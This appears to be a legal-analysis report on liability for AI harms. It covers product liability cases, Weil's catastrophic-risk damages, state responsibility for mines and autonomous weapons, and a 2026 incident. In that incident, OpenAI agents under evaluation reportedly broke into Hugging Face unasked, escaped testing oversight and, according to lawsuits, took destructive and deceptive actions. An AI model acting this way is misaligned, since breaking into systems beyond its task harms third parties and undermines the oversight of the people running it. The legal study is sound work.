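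Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act that also covers testing and development. A good example of why this matters is the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were still being evaluated, no customer had bought them, and the victim was a business. A law about products on the market that harm private individuals is badly suited to such a case. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should answer for harm that agents do before release.

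### Benavides v Tesla

American courts have no special law of this kind and apply ordinary product liability to AI. In the Key Largo case, *Benavides v Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. They said Tesla had let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to make them pay attention. Their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name Autopilot was misleading. Tesla replied that the car was not defective and that the driver, George McGee, had kept his foot on the accelerator.

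In August 2025 the jurors put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. CBT News, which covers the car trade, calls the verdict the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, so the jury valued the plaintiffs' whole loss at about $129 million. McGee's share was the remaining $86 million or so. Few drivers could pay that, and under Florida's rules the plaintiffs could not make Tesla pay it for him.

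The EU directive is more favorable to victims on this point. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else also contributed to the accident, so under that rule Tesla would have owed the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee.

Most of what Tesla owes also depends on fault. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the $200 million punitive award, about 82% of the $243 million total, depended on how Tesla behaved. If the appeal court strikes out that award but leaves the rest, Tesla will still have to pay about $43 million for a defective product.

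Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, is pending.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has urged the appeal judges not to create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The tug owners made a similar argument about radios in 1932, and Learned Hand rejected it. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, well below the punitive award, but three times the plaintiffs'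 whole loss is $387 million, so the result could depend on which figure the court multiplies.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

A chatbot's words, unlike a car, may not be a product. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included strict liability for a defective design and for failing to warn.

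The company argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product, and that the American constitution protects what its chatbots say as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

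This distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply. An age check is clearly part of the app. But if a chatbot encourages a child to keep secrets from his parents, the complaint could concern either what it told him or a design that rewards long conversations. Developers shape such replies through training, so a court could reasonably treat a pattern of them as a design choice, even if it would not treat a single sentence that way.

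No higher court will rule on the question in this case, because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. The ruling does not bind other judges, and it decided only that Garcia could try to prove her claims. She would still have had to show that the design was defective and that it caused her son's death.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks existing law does too little about the worst accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then pay for the kinds of harm that make these systems dangerous, even if they had been careful. Much of Weil's reasoning follows Shavell's: a developer that expects to pay for accidents will consider whether to release a system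 at all.

But strict liability cannot deter a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it, or that leaves no court to hear the claim. Weil therefore proposes that when a system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

Suppose a flaw in an AI system has one chance in 100,000 of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 million. The same flaw has one chance in 100 of first causing a $5 million accident. To make the developer take account of the disaster, the court must add $1 billion ($10 million ÷ 0.01) to the damages for the smaller accident. Before release, the developer then faces an extra expected cost of $10 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

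The extra damages are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, which Weil would not require in these cases. WLF's complaint about Tesla would not apply under his scheme, because the payment is meant to make the developer bear a risk, not to punish it for bad behaviour. But legislatures would probably have to act, and the constitutional limit might still apply.

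The figures are also uncertain. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, the extra damages should be $100 million, and if it is one in 10,000, they should be $10 billion. No jury can tell which estimate is right. Weil's defenders can answer that a regulator deciding whether to permit the system would face the same uncertainty, with no accident yet to learn from. That is a fair reply, though a regulator can employ specialists and revise its decision.

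### Firms that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a start-up with $50 million has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up expects to pay only $500,000, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $50 million. A $2 million precaution that halves the risk would save other people $5 million in expected harm but save the start-up only $250,000, so it wouldn't buy the precaution.

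Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million. If the start-up spends $2 million on the precaution, the premium should fall by about half, saving it about $5 million. The insurer also has reason to inspect the system. American nuclear operators already have to carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves.

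The EU directive has no such requirement. It allows states to set up funds for victims who cannot recover from anyone, but Wolf Theiss found that Slovakia's new law, for example, created none. A tenant with a valid claim against a bankrupt developer may therefore receive nothing.

### Losses that nobody will insure

Compulsory insurance works only if someone will sell it. Insurers rely on accidents being numerous and mostly independent, so that each year's premiums cover that year's claims. Suppose 10,000 landlords use the heating agent, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of a $1 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and can safely operate with $20 million or $30 million in reserve.

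Now suppose the agents are safe unless a bad update makes all of them fail at once, which has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but a single failure costs $10 billion. Few insurers could pay that, and they have no long record of AI accidents from which to estimate the chance of a bad update. They may refuse to sell cover at any price, in which case the insurance requirement would effectively ban the agents.

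Some supporters would accept that result because they think a system too dangerous to insure is too dangerous to release. But insurers may also refuse to cover a safe system because they lack data. It would be better to require as much cover as the market can supply and deal with the rest in other ways. Developers could pool part of the risk, as nuclear operators do, and the government could insure the largest losses for a fee, though taxpayers would subsidise the danger if the fee were too low. Weil's punitive damages could also address the uninsured part, but only if a smaller accident happens first.

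### Lost benefits

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes but may receive only part of the benefit it creates. In Shavell's example, suppose the agent that earns its developer $6,000 also saves the neighbours $7,000 by cutting pollution from the boiler. The total benefit is $13,000 against $10,000 of harm, so society would gain $3,000. The developer would still lose $4,000, so it still doesn't use the agent in the block.

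Driving may be the most important case. Suppose human drivers in a town would kill ten people a year, and a self-driving system would kill four. If the system's maker were strictly liable for every crash, it would pay for all four deaths. The human drivers would pay only for the deaths they caused through carelessness, which might be six of the ten. If the extra cost per death kept the system off the road, six more people would die each year.

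Defenders reply that the company captures many of the benefits through the price it charges. Families will pay more for a car that is less likely to kill them, and their insurance should cost less. If the benefits go to strangers, as with the neighbours' clean air, the government can pay for them directly, so residents do not have to sacrifice their health for them. Making human drivers strictly liable too would remove the unfair comparison between drivers and machines. These answers are good in principle, but governments often fail to pay the subsidy, so a legislature that imposed strict liability on a life-saving system alone could do more harm than good.

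### Unclear causation

Strict liability still requires proof of causation, which may be harder to prove than fault when AI is involved. Suppose a criminal uses three chatbots over several weeks to plan an attack on a water company. All three answer some of his questions, but he could have found much of the information in a library. The water company would struggle to show that any one developer caused its loss, and each developer would say that the criminal was the real cause.

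Better evidence would help, and courts can order developers to produce their logs. Presumptions like those in the EU directive put the risk of missing evidence on the party that could have kept it. A legislature could also state when a criminal's choice relieves the developer of liability. These measures would do little for the water company if the logs show that all three chatbots gave the criminal the same help.

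American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. By the time the daughters fell ill, many could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This was fair because all the pills had the same formula and were equally dangerous. AI models differ in design and in how dangerous they are, so under the same rule a careful developer with 60% of the market would have to pay 60% of the damages for attacks that a careless rival's model had probably made possible.

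## When the state must pay

The daughters in the DES case at least knew that one of a group of companies had made the pills. When two British warships hit mines off Albania in 1946, nobody could prove who had laid them, but a court still held Albania liable.

A state can be responsible even if no court convicts anyone. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) explains the rules, which a United Nations body of legal experts codified in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its international obligations. That conduct includes the acts and omissions of its soldiers and officials, even if they exceed their orders. Their state of mind usually doesn't matter, though some obligations may cover only intentional acts.

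### The Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Corfu and the Albanian coast. The British navy had swept the route for mines in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* hit another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured, though the court's summary of the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* gives 45 dead. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same place.

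In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered several explanations of who had laid the mines. Britain suggested Albania but offered no evidence, and Albania had only a few launches and motor boats. Britain also argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen crews loading mines onto two ships a few days before the explosions. The judges wanted more certainty for such a grave charge and concluded that the minelayers "remain unknown".

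Britain finally argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court held that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory, and that control of the territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because this control often prevents other states from obtaining direct evidence, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

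Some of this evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania watched the strait closely, and in May 1946 one of its batteries had fired towards two British cruisers. Shortly before the explosions, its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After Britain swept the channel in November, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines. It did not hold an inquiry either. A government that had known nothing would presumably have been angry that someone had mined its waters.

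The rest concerned what lookouts could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and experts estimated that the minelayers needed at least two hours. In January 1949 the experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past the coast on a moonless night. Observers at a monastery where Albania kept a lookout post could see it clearly and hear its engine from 1,800 metres away. The experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the minelaying, and the court found that Albania had known.

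According to *Corfu Channel Case*, a legal commentary on the judgment, this treatment of the evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof to Albania. That is partly right, because Albania's silence counted against it. But only Albania could question its coastguards. The EU's product liability rules rest on similar reasoning when they presume that a product is defective because a company has failed to disclose evidence.

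Since Albania knew of the mines, it had a duty to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. The court based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on the rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. It did not rely on the 1907 convention on sea mines, which applies only in war. Lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so there was time to warn them even if someone had laid the mines the night before. Albanian officials did nothing, and the court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

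The same reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons. Suppose a militia leaves armed robots beside a border road and the government's cameras film it. If the government warns nobody and a robot destroys a foreign lorry, the driver's state could bring a claim without proving who programmed the robot. It would be harder to show that a government knew a criminal was running AI agents from a rented server, because officials may not know what software is doing in a data centre, whereas lookouts can see a ship laying mines. The court also held that control of territory alone does not prove knowledge.

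In a second judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case (Assessment of the Amount of Compensation)* (1949), the court ordered Albania to pay £843,947. About 94% of this was for the ships, with £700,087 to replace the *Saumarez* and £93,812 for the damage to the *Volage*. The other £50,048 was for the dead and injured, less than £600 per person. This amount was based on what Britain had spent on pensions, medical treatment and administration, not on the families' losses.

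Albania did not pay for decades. In 1981 a British defence minister told Parliament that it had still paid nothing (Hansard, 1981). Britain itself had awarded war pensions to the disabled sailors. Britain could put pressure on Albania, which needed British consent to recover about 1,574 kilograms of gold from an international commission. The US State Department cable *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement* (1992) describes how a British official said he would not haggle and named a figure of $2 million, which his Albanian counterpart accepted at once. Albania settled the claim in October 1996, as the two sides concluded the transfer of the gold (Hansard, 1996). By then, fifty years after the explosions, inflation had made $2 million worth far less than the original award.

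### The war between Eritrea and Ethiopia

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from May 1998 to June 2000, and their peace agreement set up the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission to decide claims between them. Each accused the other of using landmines unlawfully. The commission rejected both accusations for lack of proof, but its *Final Award Ethiopia's Damages Claims* (2009) ordered Eritrea to pay $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines.

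International law has separate rules on how armies may fight and on when a state may use force at all. The commission had found that Eritrea broke the United Nations Charter in May 1998 by attacking the town of Badme and nearby territory. Ethiopia argued that Eritrea therefore owed compensation for mine casualties, even if laying the mines had been lawful.

Regional officials had recorded 124 deaths and 340 injuries from mines and unexploded munitions. Ethiopia claimed $1,635,622, based on what the victims would have earned in their lifetimes. It asked for all of these earnings for each death and 75% for each injury. It claimed less than $5,000 for each death in the Tigray region.

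The commission first held that Eritrea's leaders should have foreseen that Ethiopia would resist the attack on Badme and that the fighting would spread along the border. For example, neither side could risk letting the other control the main road between their capitals. The commission then described civilian casualties as a "direct and readily foreseeable consequence" of using mines. Eritrea therefore had to pay for casualties from mines laid in the areas and periods covered by its liability, whichever army had laid them and even if they exploded later.

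The commission relied on a decision by the umpire of an earlier American-German claims commission about a cargo ship that hit a mine in 1919. The war was over and either side could have laid the mine, but the umpire still attributed the loss directly to the act of laying it.

The commission made Eritrea pay for mine casualties because Eritrea had attacked Badme, not because it had laid mines. The commission had not found that Eritrea laid any mines unlawfully, and the award covered casualties from Ethiopian mines too. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, a 2026 essay on autonomous weapons, mistakenly links Eritrea's legal fault to its "initial deployment" of the mines. The essay is right, however, that the commission did not excuse Eritrea on the grounds that the mines had kept working without anyone overseeing them.

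For autonomous weapons, the award supports a claim only against a state that has unlawfully resorted to force. An Eritrean farmer who stepped on an Ethiopian mine could not have used the same reasoning, because the commission had not found that Ethiopia started the war. If Eritrea had been liable for laying mines, one could argue that any state should pay when a weapon it has left to act alone injures a civilian.

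Even Eritrea did not have to pay for all the harm that followed. A lender in Tigray had lost money when its borrowers fled or joined the army, but the commission found this loss too remote from the attack. It warned, "If all results are foreseeable, the test is meaningless." It also thought that states should not owe compensation for harm from lawful acts of war on the same basis as for harm from unlawful ones, because it feared that the rules on how to fight would then lose authority and armies would have less reason to obey them. Still, Ethiopia received about 92% of what it had claimed for mine casualties.

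Matheson (2009), in *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*, adds up all the awards between the two countries. Ethiopia was due about $174 million, while Eritrea's government was due about $161 million and individual Eritreans about $2 million, so Ethiopia would receive a net $10 million or so. There was no fund to pay the awards. The commission had asked both governments how they would get the money to civilian victims, but Matheson notes that each was technically free to keep it. A woman in Tigray who had lost a leg could therefore be counted among the 340 injured people in Ethiopia's claim and receive nothing.

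### Clearing mines and helping survivors

Some duties apply even if nobody has broken the law. Under the CCW's amended mine protocol, each side is responsible for the mines it has used, and once active fighting ends, whoever controls the land must clear or safely maintain every minefield on it. If an army mines a valley and then loses it, the new occupant must deal with the mines, and the army that laid them must provide technical and material help, as far as the occupant allows.

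The Mine Ban Convention also requires the state that controls the land to clear all anti-personnel mines from it, whoever laid them. The state normally has ten years to do this, though it can ask for more time. Other member states that are able to help must support clearance and the care of survivors, but the convention sets no amount.

These rules allow clearance to start without proof of who laid a mine. But the country that suffered the damage often has to pay for it. Foreign donors and charities fund some of the work, and families bear much of the remaining burden by caring for injured relatives or leaving their land unfarmed. Along the Ethiopian border, some displaced people had to wait for mine clearance before they could go home.

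An autonomous munition that lands in a field without exploding creates much the same problem as a mine. As with mines, a 2003 CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war puts the main duty on whoever controls the land. This approach would not work for faulty software, because usually only the army using the munition or its supplier can correct the program, whereas a clearance team can dig up a mine without its maker's help. A similar duty for autonomous weapons should therefore fall on the army or the supplier. A state that learned of a targeting fault could be required to withdraw every weapon running the same software until it had fixed the fault, and to warn people nearby, as Albania should have warned the British ships.

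### Whether military AI creates a new problem

Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. She imagines an army base with a defence system that detects armed people approaching. One night, villagers fleeing from fighters run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection. They do not respond to the warnings, and the system identifies them as a possible target.

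In one version of the story, the commander asks human sentries to check. They wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises the system to fire. If he took every feasible precaution and his mistake was honest and reasonable, Pacholska thinks he did not break the rule against attacking civilians, so his state is not responsible for the deaths. She accepts this is a gap, but says it comes from the law of war, not from AI. The result would be the same if the wrong information had come only from the sentries.

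In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. Pacholska considers this a clear violation because nobody did everything feasible to check the target. The commander acted wrongly by using such a weapon, and his acts count as acts of his state.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can violate the rule against attacking civilians. Some read the rule as objective, so that a mistaken attack violates it however careful the attacker was. Others think a violation requires some intent, and Pacholska finds more support for this view. That support includes an earlier ruling of the Eritrea-Ethiopia commission and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. On the objective reading, the state would be responsible in both versions of her story.

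She is right that the gap existed before AI, but AI could widen it, because a commander who follows a system with a good record will often be able to argue that his mistake was reasonable.

Pacholska also worries about fairness to commanders. Suppose a weapon has passed its legal review and an officer uses it in conditions like those of its tests, but it malfunctions and kills civilians. It seems unfair to put him on trial, but if he did nothing wrong, his state may not be responsible either. For weapons that can change their own rules of operation, none of which existed when she wrote, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state. Its actions would then count directly as the state's conduct, as a soldier's do. Nobody has yet tried this argument in practice.

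Pacholska's suggestion solves only half the problem, because the state must also have broken an obligation. If the rule against attacking civilians requires intent, a machine without intentions cannot break it or make an honest mistake. A court would need an objective standard for the weapon's conduct, such as the one Ayres and Balkin propose for AI in civil cases. States could agree on one, but that would be a bigger change than the "minor tweak" she describes.

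### War torts

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would make states pay in many of these cases. In *War Torts* (2016), she imagines an autonomous weapon that patrols the sea for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, a court probably could not convict anyone. She compares the problem to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many strangers and judges developed modern tort law in response. She thinks autonomous weapons are too useful to ban and argues that states should instead be strictly liable for "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of the law of war.

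That definition might not help the villagers shot by mistake, if a reasonable mistake is not a violation. A second article with the same title, Crootof (2022), *War Torts*, proposes requiring states to pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in armed conflict. War crimes trials would continue alongside these payments.

Crootof expects this to compensate more victims and give states a reason to reduce civilian harm. In the earlier example, an army replaced its soldiers with cheap munitions and hit 20 civilians a month instead of four. Under her scheme it would pay for all 20, so it would have to consider how often it used the munitions as well as how accurate they were.

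The claims commission's concern about blurring lawful and unlawful conduct also applies here. If an army pays the same amount for every civilian death, it saves money by preventing any death, but has no extra financial reason to prevent the unlawful ones. Paying more for unlawful harm would largely solve this problem.

The size of the payments is a harder problem. Ethiopia valued a lost life in Tigray at under $5,000, while an American artillery shell filled with mines costs about $13,500. If compensation depends on local earnings, an army fighting in a poor country will find it cheaper to pay for deaths than to avoid them. A fixed sum for each death, high enough to affect an army's choices, would be fairer and would spare families from proving what the victim might have earned.

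The scheme could also seem unfair to a country defending itself against an invasion, because it would have to pay when its munitions accidentally hit civilians in a war it did not choose. The Eritrea-Ethiopia award suggests that the defender could pay its victims promptly and then claim the money from the invader. But the invader may never pay, and a poor country under attack may have no money to spare.

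States may refuse to agree to any of this. Crootof herself notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, and that few have come into force. If governments would not accept liability for pollution, they are unlikely to agree to pay for lawful acts of war.

### Immunity and access to courts

A good claim can still fail if no court has the authority to hear it. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and only against states that have accepted its authority. An injured farmer therefore depends on his government to take up his case, and the government may decide that a trade deal with the other state matters more.

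He could instead sue in his own country, but states are generally immune from claims in foreign courts over what their armed forces do in war. Italian courts made an exception for victims of Nazi war crimes, but in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that this violated Germany's immunity. If a state can block lawsuits over deliberate atrocities, it can almost certainly block one over a software error. Suing in the country that used the weapon may be no easier. American law, for example, protects both the military and its contractors.

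"You don't really have liability in war," the philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. He pointed out that the American military could sue the supplier of a faulty weapon, but that would not help someone the weapon wrongly hit.

Some victims can also turn to human rights courts. Oxford Political Review cites *Santo Domingo v Colombia* (2012), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Colombia responsible after its air force dropped a cluster munition on a Colombian village, killing 17 people. But these courts can hear claims only against states that have accepted their authority, and judges have disagreed about how far the courts can examine attacks abroad.

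In practice, the victim of a mistaken strike may have to rely on a voluntary payment. Pacholska notes that states, even when they have clearly broken the law, often compensate civilians without admitting legal responsibility. Such payments can arrive much sooner than the compensation in the Corfu Channel case did, but the army that fired the weapon decides who is paid and how much.

An independent claims board could take that decision away from the army. It could pay a fixed amount to anyone who proved that a particular weapon had injured them, and leave questions of blame to others. The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission similarly proposed, at the start of its work, fixed sums for different categories of individual victims, but the two governments brought their claims as states instead.

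## One incident judged by each test

State immunity blocks many lawsuits against armies, but it does not protect a private company. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, over about two and a half days. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating the agents at the time, and nobody had told them to break in. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and said its own agents had carried it out. The company said it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

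Hugging Face is better placed to get compensation than most mine victims, because it knows whose agents did the damage and OpenAI can probably afford to pay. The main obstacles to a claim are the legal tests.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during testing, and that the company "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. California still has to prove these allegations.

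The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or disturbance that affects the community at large. It also accuses OpenAI of deception under California's Unfair Competition Law, because the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring its safety policy calls for.

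The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised. A court could uphold it if OpenAI took less care than it had promised, even if it took as much care as anyone else. The claim would fail against a careless company that had promised nothing.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the danger and give up profits from the practices at issue. It also wants each defendant fined $2,500 per violation. None of that money would go to Hugging Face. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each Californian who had read a misleading assurance, and a million had, they would owe $5 billion.

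OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to "single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta, however, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

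OpenAI is right that other laboratories have this problem too. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits make similar allegations against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their examples include a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. But a common failing is not a defence to negligence, as the tug owners without radios found in 1932. The reply could even hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable, though much depends on when they identified it.

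### Intent

California does not accuse anyone at OpenAI of wanting the agents to attack Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed a separate suit on 29 September that comes closest to an intent test. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

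Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the legal theory. California's computer-crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer or causes someone or something else to do so. LASST also cites AB 316, which bars the defence that the agents acted autonomously.

LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. Even if that is true, it may not be enough, because OpenAI could have known this without knowing that the agents would break into another company's systems. That state of mind is closer to recklessness. And if OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, it did not know about the break-in while it was happening.

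A court could instead attribute intent to the agents, as Gervais and Nay propose, and then hold OpenAI responsible. That approach fits this incident better than the heating agent's case, because these agents set out to break into Hugging Face, while the heating agent was cutting a bill when the tenant fell ill. LASST cites a report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and alleges that some agents' recorded reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical".

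That evidence is little proof of what anyone at OpenAI knew. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what caused its behaviour. The record may be more useful for proving negligence, because someone who had read it in time could have stopped the attack.

LASST is seeking court orders and its legal fees, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action. LASST therefore must show its own injury, and points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses under the same computer-crime law, but it too would have to prove knowledge. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

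### Negligence

Hugging Face would have a better chance with a negligence claim. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take a precaution that a reasonable laboratory would have taken, and that this precaution would probably have prevented or shortened the attack.

Hugging Face could probably show that OpenAI owed it a duty. A company that tests agents able to hack computers should have the owners of other computers in mind. The kind of harm would also be foreseeable if a court described it as "agents under test breaking into someone else's systems", even if nobody could have predicted that the victim would be Hugging Face. California adds that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This helps less than it might seem, because warning that criminals may use AI for hacking is different from warning that a laboratory's own agents may hack someone unasked.

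The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two faults. If OpenAI's staff saw the signs and carried on without a good reason, they may have been reckless, which could support punitive damages. If nobody was looking, they were at most negligent. Bonta has since made the stronger claim in his newsletter, that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face would not need to prove whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, because a reasonable laboratory would do neither.

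The incident left far more evidence than a mine does. OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August, and OpenAI presumably holds detailed records. If OpenAI broke its own monitoring policy, that would also be useful evidence, because it would suggest that the company considered the monitoring worthwhile and practicable, as Uber's earlier use of a second operator did for that precaution. It would not prove negligence, since a company can set itself a higher standard than the law does, and courts should not discourage that.

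The safeguards that OpenAI strengthened afterwards are less useful to a claimant. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of losing a lawsuit.

OpenAI could reply that the monitoring available in July would not have caught the attack in time. If that is true, the claim fails on causation.

OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it cannot easily blame a customer the way the developer of the heating agent could blame the landlord. California attributes the attack to the company's culture rather than to a particular employee. The state has also named a hundred unidentified defendants, a common practice in California that lets a claimant add people or companies later.

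Hugging Face could claim what it spent on investigating the attack and repairing its systems, and perhaps its lost business. But most of this is lost money, which courts are less willing to compensate, so even strong evidence of carelessness might win it only a modest sum. Other victims could get less. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents also reached employee records at other organisations, including names, birth dates and addresses. An employee whose address an agent saw, but who suffered no resulting fraud, would struggle to prove any loss.

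### Strict liability

Product liability does not fit the incident, because OpenAI had not sold or released the system it was testing.

Hugging Face could argue instead that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous. Few companies do it, and OpenAI's own reply to California suggests that care may not remove the risk, since every major laboratory has the problem. The four nonprofits allege that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

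This argument seems to conflict with a negligence claim, which needs a precaution that would have prevented the harm. But both can be true if better monitoring would have stopped this attack and still left a serious risk of others. A bigger obstacle is that the rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm, and the agents harmed computer systems and data.

The rule on employers may fit best. Unlike the landlord, OpenAI had trained its agents, set them to work and was in a position to stop them. It could argue that hacking Hugging Face was not part of their job, just as an employer might argue that a driver who borrows the work van for a wedding is not doing his job. But California alleges that OpenAI's models often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their assigned tasks. Such a model would be more like a clerk who burgles an office to finish an assignment. The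 clerk is closer to doing his job than the driver, though a court might still decide that burglary is outside it.

Hugging Face could use the rule only if a court extended it to software. Hugging Face could then claim the same losses as in a negligence case without showing what OpenAI's staff had done wrong.

### Public nuisance

Suppose a factory stores leaking drums of solvent beside a reservoir. Nobody has fallen ill, so nobody can sue for an injury. But the drums endanger everyone who drinks the water, so a public official can ask a court to make the factory move them under public nuisance law. Courts usually use intent, negligence and strict liability to decide who pays for harm that one person has already suffered, while public nuisance protects the community and lets a court act before the harm happens.

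In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must also show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which requires the court to weigh the danger against the value of the activity. The defendant's knowledge can also matter. In a 2017 case about lead paint in homes, a California appeals court relied on proof that the manufacturers had promoted the paint knowing it was hazardous. The manufacturers had to know about the hazard, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the manufacturers foresaw a particular child's poisoning. Similarly, California could succeed against OpenAI without proving that anyone there foresaw an attack on Hugging Face.

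The state argues that governments and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments. This resembles the case for strict liability. An order that made OpenAI pay for better containment would shift some of this cost back to the company.

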